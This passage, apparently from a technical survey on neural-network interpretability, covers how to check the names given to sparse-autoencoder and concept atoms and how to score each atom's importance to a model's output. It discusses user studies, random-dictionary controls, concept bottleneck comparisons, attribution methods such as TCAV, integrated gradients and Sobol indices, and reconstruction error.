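An atom's strongest examples can leave out exceptions to its name, as they did for the absorbed "starts with S" atom. They can also make an atom look more specific than it is, since one whose strongest examples are legal contracts might respond weakly to all formal prose. A few examples also tend to share several properties, so nine photographs of birds on branches can't show whether the atom stands for birds, branches or blurred green backgrounds.

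An analyst can name an atom in CLIP's space after the nearest word. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* describes a method that searches about 20,000 common English words for the one whose text vector is most similar to the atom. The search always returns a word, even if no word describes the atom. The modality gap keeps the similarity low even for good matches, so bad matches are hard to spot.

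### Scoring descriptions automatically

Nobody can read the examples for 100,000 atoms, so a language model usually writes the descriptions and another one tests them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a typical procedure:

1. Give a model up to 15 of the atom's strongest passages and ask for a short description.
2. Build a test set of 50 passages that activate the atom at various strengths and 50 random passages that don't.
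3. Give a second model the description and ask which of the 100 passages activate the atom.
4. Record the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a variant called fuzzing, which marks individual tokens in each passage and has the second model judge whether they are the ones that activate the atom. An older method, simulation, predicts the strength of each activation but takes much more compute.

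Half of the test passages activate the atom, but far fewer passages in ordinary text do. Suppose an atom is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits all of those passages and 1% of the rest. The description scores 0.995 on the balanced test. In ordinary text, however, it fits about ten inactive passages for every active one, so predicting that the atom is active whenever the description fits would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

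### User studies of ICE and CRAFT

For ICE, Zhang and colleagues recruited 157 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into nine groups, one for each combination of three networks and three extraction methods. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five sets of example images, all from the same class. They then described the concepts in one or two words. Each person did five practice images and then 15 test images. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored below that.

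| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA on all three networks, but its lead over K-means was statistically significant only on Inception-V3. K-means also clustered the activations that NMF used rather than ACE's image segments, so the study is good evidence against PCA but only weak evidence against ACE.

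Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. On the first network, the PCA and NMF groups were both 78% confident on average, but the PCA group was right 38% of the time and the NMF group 74%. The methods differed less in naming than in matching. The similarity between people's descriptions varied significantly between methods only for the bird network.

Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's concepts help people predict what a classifier will do. Participants studied images along with the classifier's decisions and an explanation, then predicted its decisions on new images. The utility score is their accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

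| Task | CRAFT | ACE | Best heatmap method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf, with a biased classifier | 1.53 | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| Leaves that are hard for non-experts | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.13 |
| Kit fox or red fox, with complex errors | 0.87 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

CRAFT raised average accuracy on the husky task from about 62% to 94%, but on the fox task people did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation. The concepts seem to help when a classifier relies on one simple cue, such as the background, and much less when its errors have complicated causes. CRAFT's full explanation also includes heatmaps that locate each concept. Without them, it scored 1.38 on the husky task, which is a fairer number to compare with ACE's.

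Fel and colleagues ran another study with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 laypeople to check whether the concepts are coherent. Participants saw five image crops and had to find the one that came from a different concept. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the laypeople 61%. When the crops came from one of CRAFT's sub-concepts, the figures rose to 75% and 67%, though only the laypeople's improvement was statistically significant.

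In a second task, participants placed a crop with its sub-concept rather than with the broader concept about three-quarters of the time. This is limited evidence that the sub-concepts mean something to people, because a narrower group containing the crop will usually resemble the crop more closely than the broader group does, whether or not the narrower group has a clear meaning.

### User studies of sparse autoencoders

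Newer studies include SAEs, but some of their tasks are easy to pass. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students looked at visualisations of SAE features and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" when asked whether each feature was interpretable. No answer could be wrong, so the ratings measure whether people see a pattern, but not whether they have identified it correctly.

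*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 people to describe two atoms of a matching-pursuit SAE from five images each. The researchers had picked one atom for bare branches and one for bodies of water. They removed responses that were missing or very vague for both atoms, such as "I don't know". Those responses are evidence that an atom is unclear, so removing them favours the dictionary. The survey covered only two atoms and took 25 minutes on average, which shows why researchers want to automate the work.

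Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these studies, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. They trained TopK SAEs on six vision transformers and chose 500 to 1,300 features per network, each important for classifying at least one image in a varied sample. For each feature, participants saw nine strongly activating images, heatmaps of where the feature was active, and a synthetic image that activates it. One group then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and another group described the feature in words.

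On a scale where 50 is chance, the clicks scored 86 for a standard classifier, about 80 for DINOv3 and CLIP, and 71 for DINOv2 and SigLIP. Descriptions of the standard classifier's features also agreed more with one another and fitted the images better than those for the four newer networks of the same size. Features were more interpretable in networks where they were active in small, compact regions, but not in networks that did better on other tasks.

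Confidence ratings were again misleading. DINOv2's features received the highest ratings but came last in clicking accuracy and in agreement between descriptions. DINOv2 is also one of the networks on which researchers have most often demonstrated vision SAEs.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people see images that strongly and weakly activate a neuron, then choose which of two new images activates it. They replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60% on ResNet-50 and 54% on a vision transformer, apparently by working out what the neuron did *not* respond to. In the original test, people scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on the transformer, but the transformer's score was further above its baseline. ICE's five-way matching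 may have a similar weakness, since participants could also eliminate candidates.

### Untrained networks and random dictionaries

Colin and colleagues compare networks, each with a trained SAE, but testing whether the network's own training matters requires a control network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, descriptions of the atoms scored about as well with random weights as with trained ones. The gap was wider in small models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found different scores for trained and random networks.

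The descriptions of the random networks' atoms could be accurate because a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can learn an atom for a particular word, such as "river". When Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time the token appeared, the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore show that an atom tracks something describable in the text, though the network may have represented it before any training.

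To measure how abstract the atoms were, Heap and colleagues calculated how evenly each atom's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, whose atoms kept responding to one or a few tokens. This is only a rough measure of abstraction, since an atom could respond to many unrelated tokens, but it distinguished the trained networks from the random ones when the description scores did not. Refitting the dictionary did the same for GPT-2.

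*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the trained network and makes part of the SAE random instead. On Gemma-2-2B, it compares ordinary SAEs with three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the atoms keep their random starting directions.
- **Frozen encoder:** the detection weights stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the atoms.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the atoms may move, but their cosine similarity to their starting directions must stay at 0.8 or more.

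The soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for automatic descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary SAE, and matched it at editing facts such as which country Paris is in. But this baseline is much less random than it sounds. In a layer of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.02. An atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to a new one, which leaves plenty of room to learn a concept.

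The fully frozen versions are better controls, and they did worse on most measures. They explained about 60% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, and scored roughly 0.6 on fact editing, compared with 0.73. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of atoms had a description score above 0.7. Even so, the best single atom from a frozen-decoder SAE predicted concepts such as sentiment as well as the best atom from a trained one (both 0.70). Among more than 70,000 atoms, some will match a given concept by chance. The paper concludes that the usual tests are too weak, but explicitly does not claim that SAEs learn nothing.

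### Labelled concepts as a partial reference

Human-labelled concepts offer another kind of check. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that first predicts labelled concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the class from them. If W has one row per concept, the concept scores for an activation a are

c = σ(aWᵀ + b),

where σ squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1. A linear layer then turns c into class scores. Training usually minimises the classification error plus a penalty for predicting the wrong concepts. Some CBMs instead fix W in advance, using word vectors or the atoms of an SAE.

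*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (December 2025) treats W as a dictionary and c as a code. Because c is never negative, the paper can compare CBMs with SAEs through their cones. A dictionary's cone is the set of all vectors that its atoms can form with non-negative coefficients. For example, the cone of the atoms (1, 0) and (1, 1) is the 45-degree wedge between them. It contains their sum, (2, 1), but not (0, 1), which would require subtracting the first atom from the second.

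An SAE should find many concepts that nobody labelled, so most of its atoms need no match in the CBM. The paper asks only whether a few SAE atoms can reproduce each labelled concept. For each row v of W, it finds the coefficients α ≥ 0 that minimise

‖v − αD‖² + λ Σⱼ αⱼ.

*Coverage* is the total squared length of the reproduced vectors αD divided by that of the original vectors v. *Predictability* is the share of the variance in the CBM's concept scores explained by a linear regression on the SAE's codes. After each atom is matched to a concept, an F1 score measures how well the strongest atoms agree with the strongest concepts on each image.

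The parallel between the two models is looser than the paper suggests. A CBM doesn't rebuild the activation from its concept scores. The rows of W are therefore filters, while an SAE's atoms are patterns. This makes coverage a questionable measure from the start, and the random controls on ResNet-50 confirm the problem:

| Images | Dictionary | Concepts | Coverage | Predictability | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
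| ImageNet | Trained | Labelled | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet | Random | Labelled | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Birds | Trained | Labelled | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Birds | Random | Labelled | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Birds | Trained | Random | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

On ImageNet, the random dictionary has five times the coverage of the trained one but less than half its predictability. The paper explains that random atoms spread in all directions and so have a wider cone. These dictionaries had 4,096 atoms in 2,048 dimensions. By Wendel's theorem, the cone of that many random directions has a 50% chance of being the whole space, in which case only the penalty on the coefficients keeps coverage below 1. Trained atoms stay closer to the directions that the activations occupy.

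Predictability is a better measure, but it can be high even when the dictionary or the concepts are random. In the bird results, a random dictionary reached 0.85, and a trained dictionary explained 71% of the variance in the scores of meaningless random concepts. A value of 0.7 or 0.8 therefore means little without the matching control.

### How size and sparsity change the scores

The paper also varied the number of atoms and the share active at once. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it found:

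| Atoms | Share active | Coverage | Predictability | Activation match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| 4,096 | 0.5% | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 | 0.5% | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 16,384 | 0.5% | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 8,192 | 0.12% | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 8,192 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| 8,192 | 10% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.15 |

The last column measures how strongly a typical atom's codes correlate with those of the closest labelled concepts. A larger dictionary as a whole predicts the concepts better, but its typical atom resembles any one concept less. This would be expected if the extra atoms split concepts or represent unlabelled ones.

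The sparsity results support a moderate setting, since predictability and the activation match both peak when around 1% to 2% of atoms are active. The evidence for the paper's preferred size, twice as many atoms as dimensions, is weaker. The paper reports that coverage levels off beyond that size, but here coverage quadruples when the number of atoms doubles again.

Larger dictionaries also make the regression easier. On the bird photographs, predictability reached a perfect 1.0000 with 8,192 atoms, probably because the dataset has only about 6,000 images in each of its training and test halves. A regression with more atoms than images can fit any scores exactly, even if the dictionary is imperfect.

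### Whether human labels are the right reference

People did less of the labeling than the method's description suggests. For ImageNet, a vision-language model annotated the images, and the researchers kept 3,545 of its 5,305 concepts. People did label the bird photographs, but the researchers then took a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species has the same labels. A cardinal photographed from behind is still labeled with the beak most cardinals have, so an atom that accurately tracks visible beaks would lose points.

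The result also depends on which concepts are on the list. In the paper's test with huskies and wolves, reducing the number of labelled concepts from 70 to 35 lowered coverage from 0.71 to 0.57, even though the SAE stayed the same.

A more basic objection is that a network may use concepts people have no word for. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent argument by Nick Cammarata that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern. His example is InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars, which he now interprets as a detector of a shape they share. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had used such a neuron as evidence of polysemanticity. If he is right, scoring atoms against labels like "cat" and "car" would penalize an atom that exactly matches a concept the network uses.

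Labelled concepts are still useful if the analyst weighs successes and failures differently. If a dictionary recovers them better than random controls do, that is some evidence that it has found real structure. If it misses a particular concept, that is weak evidence against it, unless the network clearly needs that concept.

### Concepts as sets of examples

An atom can pass a test for a concept and still have the wrong name. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the developers of ICE, show why by treating a concept as the set of data points it applies to, and an atom as the set of data points on which it is active. They distinguish three levels of agreement:

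- **Detection:** the atom is active on every member of the concept, and possibly on other things.
- **Separation:** it is also inactive on everything else in the data.
- **Approximation:** the two sets nearly match across the whole activation space, including regions where there are no data.

Searching for an atom that matches a concept can give a different answer from searching for a concept that matches an atom. Suppose an atom is active on all 100 tigers in a dataset and on all 300 cars. Someone looking for a tiger detector will find this atom because it misses no tigers, but the name "tiger" will be wrong for three-quarters of the images that activate it.

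Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement on artificial two-dimensional clusters, some of which overlapped. For each cluster, they chose the group of atoms that best represented it, then identified which cluster best described that group. This was a different cluster at least 80% of the time when the atoms active throughout the original cluster also covered all of another cluster, and less than 5% of the time when they covered no other cluster.

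They then examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using nearly 169,000 tokens grouped by first letter. For each letter, they took the most selective atom that was active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens. Only 5% of these atoms closely matched their letter. The atom for "b", for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so a better name might be "a b near the start". A rule describing this atom scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but had an F1 score of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

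The definition is strict because it counts an atom as active however small its coefficient. Ignoring weak activations might make some atoms match their letters better. The first-letter task also covers only spelling, so atoms for topics or tone could behave differently.

Several atoms without clear names can also represent a concept well together. In the artificial data, the best single ReLU atom for a cluster surrounded by others had an F1 score of 0.41. Requiring seven atoms to be active at once raised the score to 0.89, because each atom excluded some of the neighbours. Discarding every atom without a clear name could therefore remove part of a good description.

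### A minimum set of checks

Before publishing a list of named atoms, an analyst should at least do the following:

1. **Look beyond the strongest examples.** Write the name after seeing weak and medium activations too, along with inputs that fit the name but leave the atom inactive.
2. **Test the name in both directions.** On new data in natural proportions, report how many of the atom's activations fit the name and how many inputs that fit the name activate the atom.
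3. **Give people a task they can fail.** Choose atoms at random and ask participants to predict where or when each one will be active. Keep the "I don't know" answers, and repeat the task with uninformative examples to find the real chance level. With 100 atoms, the standard error on the share that pass is at most five percentage points.
4. **Run the same tests on controls.** Use a dictionary with frozen random atoms, one with a frozen random encoder, and a trained dictionary for a randomised copy of the network. Report the difference from each control next to the raw score.
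5. **Compare with labelled concepts, if there are any.** Use predictability and a measure of individual matches rather than coverage alone, evaluate the regression on images it was not fitted to, and include random concepts.

An atom that fails the second check needs a better name or none. If the whole dictionary does no better than its controls, the names may still describe the data accurately, but they are not evidence of what the network has learned.

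## Measuring how much each atom matters to the output

An atom can have an accurate name and help rebuild the activations without affecting the network's decision, as with the asphalt in photographs of police vans. The second half of the 2023 unification deals with this problem. Fel and colleagues write g for the part of the network after the chosen layer and feed it the reconstruction zD in place of the activation a. The output, such as a class score, then depends on the code:

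y = g(zD).

Attribution methods can then treat the coefficients as they would pixels and give each atom an importance score.

### TCAV as a gradient

If the coefficient zⱼ grows by a small amount ε, the reconstruction moves by εdⱼ. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

∂g(zD)/∂zⱼ = ∇g(zD) · dⱼ,

which is the directional derivative of the output along the atom. Kim and colleagues use the same derivative in TCAV, with a labelled CAV in place of dⱼ, and take it at the original activation instead of the reconstruction. The TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which this derivative is positive. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.8. Their check for consistency across retrained CAVs is a t-test of whether the average score differs from 0.5.

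The score counts only signs, so a tiny positive effect counts as much as a large one. The derivative also leaves out the value of zⱼ. It measures how a small increase in the concept would change the output, which may be unrelated to how much the concept contributed to the output for a given image.

Both problems are worst at the penultimate layer, where the class score is a·w + b for some weights w and bias b. The derivative there is dⱼ·w for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. In earlier layers the derivative varies between images, but Fel and colleagues point out in CRAFT that gradients become noisier farther from the output.

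### Scores that change the code

Several other methods take the size of the coefficient into account:

- **Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by zⱼ.
- **Occlusion** sets zⱼ to zero and records how far the output falls.
- **RISE** multiplies the coefficients by random numbers between 0 and 1, and averages the output over the trials that leave zⱼ at full strength.
- **Integrated gradients** adds up the derivative along a straight path from a baseline code z′, usually all zeros, to the actual code z.

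The standard formula for integrated gradients is

(zⱼ − z′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂ⱼg((z′ + α(z − z′))D) dα,

where ∂ⱼ is the derivative with respect to the jth coefficient. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) shows that these scores always add up to the difference between the output at z and the output at the baseline.

The main text of the 2023 paper prints a different path, from z − z′ to z′. With a baseline of zero, this is the correct path in reverse and gives the same integral, but with any other baseline it is wrong. The appendix has the standard formula, and the experiments used a baseline of zero, so the misprint shouldn't affect the results.

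CRAFT uses total Sobol indices, which come from sensitivity analysis. The method multiplies each coefficient by its own random number mⱼ between 0 and 1 and observes how much the output varies. The total index of atom j is

E[Var(y | all m except mⱼ)] / Var(y).

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, after fixing every multiplier except mⱼ. It includes the atom's own effect and all its interactions with other atoms. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), which applies the method to image regions, also describes a first-order index that excludes these interactions.

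If the output is linear and atom j contributes cⱼ to it, the total index reduces to cⱼ² divided by the sum of all squared contributions. Contributions of 3 and −1 get indices of 0.9 and 0.1. Squaring removes the sign, so an atom that counts strongly against a class can rank as highly as one that counts for it.

Unlike TCAV, most of these methods give a score for each image. For the class "lemon", Fel and colleagues found that the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the images. When a pile of round yellow objects was the most important concept, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

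### Deletion and insertion tests

To compare importance scores, Fel and colleagues adapted three tests of pixel importance. Concept deletion sets the atoms' coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important atom, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them one at a time, so a larger area is better. The paper describes the insertion order as increasing importance, but its proof adds the most important atom first. The third test removes random groups of atoms and correlates the fall in output with each group's total importance.

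In CRAFT, Sobol indices produced steeper deletion and insertion curves than TCAV scores on more than 100,000 images. *FACE* (2025), a later extraction method, uses Sobol indices for this reason.

### Why four methods are optimal at the penultimate layer

At the penultimate layer, the class score of the reconstruction is

y = b + Σⱼ zⱼ(dⱼ·w) = b + Σⱼ cⱼ.

Setting zⱼ to zero lowers the score by exactly cⱼ, whichever other atoms are present. Deleting the n atoms with the largest contributions therefore lowers the score most, and the same order is best for insertion. Fel and colleagues prove this with matroids, combinatorial structures in which greedy choices are optimal, but here it is enough to sort the atoms by contribution.

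Gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all equal cⱼ in this case. RISE gives b plus half of the sum of cⱼ and all the contributions together, which ranks the atoms in the same order. All four methods are therefore optimal on deletion and insertion. They also reach a correlation of 1 on the third test, because their scores are the contributions themselves or a rescaled and shifted version of them. (The paper's formula for integrated gradients in the linear case has a stray factor of ½, but this doesn't change the ranking.)

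Plain gradients aren't optimal because they leave out zⱼ, and Sobol indices can fail because they leave out the sign of each contribution. If two atoms contribute 3 and −4 to the class score, deleting atoms in Sobol order would remove the second one first and raise the score.

The theorem is a good reason to use the simplest method. *ConSim* (2025), which tests whether explanations help someone predict a model's outputs, chose gradient times input for this reason. But the result covers raw class scores, not the probabilities computed from them, and it assumes the dictionary is already fixed.

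### Why the result does not extend to earlier layers

Between an earlier layer and the output, the network can respond to combinations of concepts. Suppose the output is

y = 3 · wheel · window + 2 · trunk,

and all three coefficients are 1, so y = 5. The wheel and the window matter only together. The methods now disagree:

| Score | Wheel | Window | Trunk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the atom to an empty code | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
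| Occlusion | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 5 |

Only the integrated gradients scores add up to the output. In the deletion test, removing the wheel or the window first is best because it lowers the output to 2, while removing the trunk lowers it only to 3. In the insertion test, adding the trunk first is best because neither the wheel nor the window changes the output alone. So no ranking, and therefore no importance score, can be optimal on both tests.

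Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, tested how closely the effects of SAE atoms add up in real networks. They removed random subsets of the 16 most active atoms for each prompt and measured how well a sum of single-atom effects predicted the model's behaviour. The additive model left some of the variation unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often only a small share. In the main experiments it ranked subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding terms for pairs of atoms raised this to 0.996.

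The additive model did much worse when Ma and colleagues combined steering directions on a set of exam questions. Its rank correlation was 0.59, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.78. Single-atom scores seem good enough for ranking the atoms already active in an input, but less reliable for predicting the combined effect of several edits.

### The same logit from different atoms

Importance scores also depend on the dictionary, even when every reconstruction is exact. Take an activation of (4, 1) and class weights of (1, −2), with no bias. The logit, or raw class score, is 4 − 2 = 2. Three dictionaries rebuild the activation perfectly:

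| Atoms | Code | Contributions to the logit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 3 and −1 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (4, 1) | 4 and −2 |
| (1, 0) and (3, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 |

The atoms and codes are all non-negative, so NMF would allow any of these dictionaries. The contributions always add up to 2, and each set is optimal on the deletion and insertion tests for its own dictionary. But the atom (1, 0), which is in all three dictionaries, contributes 3, 4 or 1, because its coefficient depends on the other atom. With the first two dictionaries, something in the image also seems to count against the class, but not with the third.

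An ambiguous dictionary therefore makes importance ambiguous too, even when the importance score is faithful. The same problem occurs in trained SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked atoms by how much removing each one worsened a language model's predictions, then checked whether the top 50 reappeared in other training runs. In five of the ten models, the top atoms were less reproducible than randomly chosen ones. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random atoms.

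They trace this to massive activations, a few extremely large values that put most of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction in many ways. For example, it can write (10, 0) as 6.25 · (0.8, 0.6) + 6.25 · (0.8, −0.6), where the second entries cancel. Deleting the first atom leaves (5, −3.75), even though the second entry of the original activation was 0. In the four models where Delisle and Tan separated the two effects, 88–100% of the damage came from broken cancellation like this. The large importance scores are therefore weak evidence of what the atoms represent.

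A penalty on large codes can remove this cause. A single atom along (1, 0) needs a coefficient of 10, while the pair needs coefficients that sum to 12.5, so the penalty favours the single atom. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty to TopK raised the share of top-50 atoms found in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or error. Setting the dominant direction aside before training also worked. In the two Gemma 2 models, where that direction was less dominant, the top atoms were already reproducible.

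Delisle and Tan found the problem only at the very top of the ranking. Across all atoms, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, which helps reconcile their results with the earlier finding of Gerasimov and colleagues that removing unstable atoms hardly affects GPT-2's predictions. The problem is therefore more likely to affect an analyst who publishes a short list of the most important atoms than one who studies the whole dictionary.

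Additivity might help to choose between dictionaries. When Ma and colleagues replaced the SAE atoms' contributions with random mixtures of them that had the same total, the additive model left more variation unexplained in all 18 comparisons. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained variation rose from 2% to 12%. This suggests that the atoms are better units than random mixtures, although comparing them with a second trained dictionary would be a harder test. The comparison can't distinguish between dictionaries at the penultimate layer, where every dictionary is perfectly additive.

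### What the reconstruction leaves out

The examples so far have had no reconstruction error. Suppose the code for (4, 1) may use only one of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best reconstruction is (4, 0), which keeps 94% of the activation's squared length. But its logit is 4, twice the true value. Importance scores explain g(zD), so they would fully account for the logit of 4 instead of the network's actual logit of 2.

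*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between two errors. The first is the difference between the network's output and the output from the reconstruction. The second is the difference between the output from the reconstruction and the sum of the importance scores. The second error is zero at the penultimate layer.

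For a single linear class score, the first error is at most ‖w‖ times the length of the residual, e = a − zD. In the example, this limit is about 2.24 and the actual error is 2. On ResNet-50, Kůr and colleagues found that the error across all class scores was only about a quarter of the corresponding limit, because most of the residual lay in directions that hardly affect the output. They also trained new functions to predict the output from the codes, but this reduced the error by at most about 9%, so most of the missing information was apparently not in the codes.

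Variance explained can be a poor guide to this loss. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lay along one dominant direction. Outside that direction, the SAEs left 33% of the variance unexplained.

A better method is to replace a with zD, run the rest of the network and measure the change in output directly. For language models, researchers usually report the increase in cross-entropy, the loss for predicting the next token. For a vision model, *Mind the Tail* (2026) reports the fall in classification accuracy and the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities have shifted. Another common measure is the percentage of loss recovered, where 0% means doing no better than deleting the activation. Deleting a layer's activations usually ruins a model, so even with a high percentage recovered, the model can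 perform much worse than the original.

The loss can be large. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that inserting SAE reconstructions can make a language model perform like one trained with only 10% of the compute. According to *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), models that replace part of the original computation with sparse features match the original model's output only about half the time, even on fairly simple behaviours. Better dictionaries may improve these figures. In Delisle and Tan's work, when one direction dominated, removing it before training reduced the damage from reconstruction by up to 44% at the same sparsity.

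An analyst can avoid this damage by writing the activation as a = zD + e and keeping the residual e fixed while changing the code z. The network then behaves exactly as before if the code is left unchanged. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) adds the residual back explicitly, and *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) gets the same effect by subtracting the chosen atoms' contributions from the original activation.

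A ranking of named atoms should also include a row for the residual, with its own importance score. In the one-atom example, the atom contributes 4 and the residual contributes −2, which add up to the true logit. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* notes that in studies of language-model circuits, the residual is often among the most important contributors. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided the residual into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't, and found that both add to the model's loss.

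### Choosing concepts that predict the output

The alternative is to choose concepts for how well they preserve the prediction in the first place. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a set of concepts as

(accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance).

To compute the first accuracy, they take the inner product of the activation with each concept vector and set low values to zero. A small trained network turns the resulting scores back into an activation, and the rest of the original network makes the prediction.

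Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, and it can differ greatly from the completeness of each concept alone. Suppose a network outputs 1 when an odd number of m independent concepts are present, each with probability ½. Knowing whether m − 1 of them are present doesn't help predict the output, so the completeness of those m − 1 concepts is 0, and adding the last one raises it to 1.

Yeh and colleagues divide the credit using Shapley values from game theory. Their score, ConceptSHAP, is the gain in completeness from adding a concept, averaged over every order in which the concepts could be added. In this example, each concept gets 1/m.

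Their extraction method chooses concept vectors that maximise the probability of the correct label. It also rewards vectors that lie close to a group of similar image patches or text fragments, and penalises vectors that resemble one another. In a test with artificial images, only 5 of 15 shapes affected the labels. Participants who looked at each concept's closest patches identified all five shapes with this method, and between 2.75 and 3.9 on average with ACE, K-means and PCA. The result illustrates a difference in aims, since minimising reconstruction error does not specifically favour shapes that affect the labels.

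For a classifier of film reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. Adding phrases typical of one negative concept, such as "wasting my time", to the end of reviews lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, so the classifier responded to what the concept picked out.

However, a set of concepts can be complete without explaining anything. At the penultimate layer, a single vector along w predicts the logit perfectly, because its inner product with the activation is the logit (apart from the bias). The requirement that concepts resemble groups of patches is meant to prevent this, so the concepts' meaning depends on that requirement rather than on completeness. Completeness also doesn't determine which atoms are right, because invertible mixtures of the concepts' inner products carry the same information. And because Yeh and colleagues measure accuracy against the true labels,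 predictions from the concepts could score well even if their mistakes differ from the network's. Kůr and colleagues instead compare the predictions with the network's own outputs.

SAEs can also be trained to preserve a model's output, with a similar risk. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) did this with a language model. Its SAEs explained more of the model's performance per feature than ordinary SAEs, but the activations in later layers were much further from the originals, so the model may have reached the same predictions through different computations. Adding a penalty for errors in those activations kept nearly all of the gain and brought them about as close to the originals as ordinary SAEs did.
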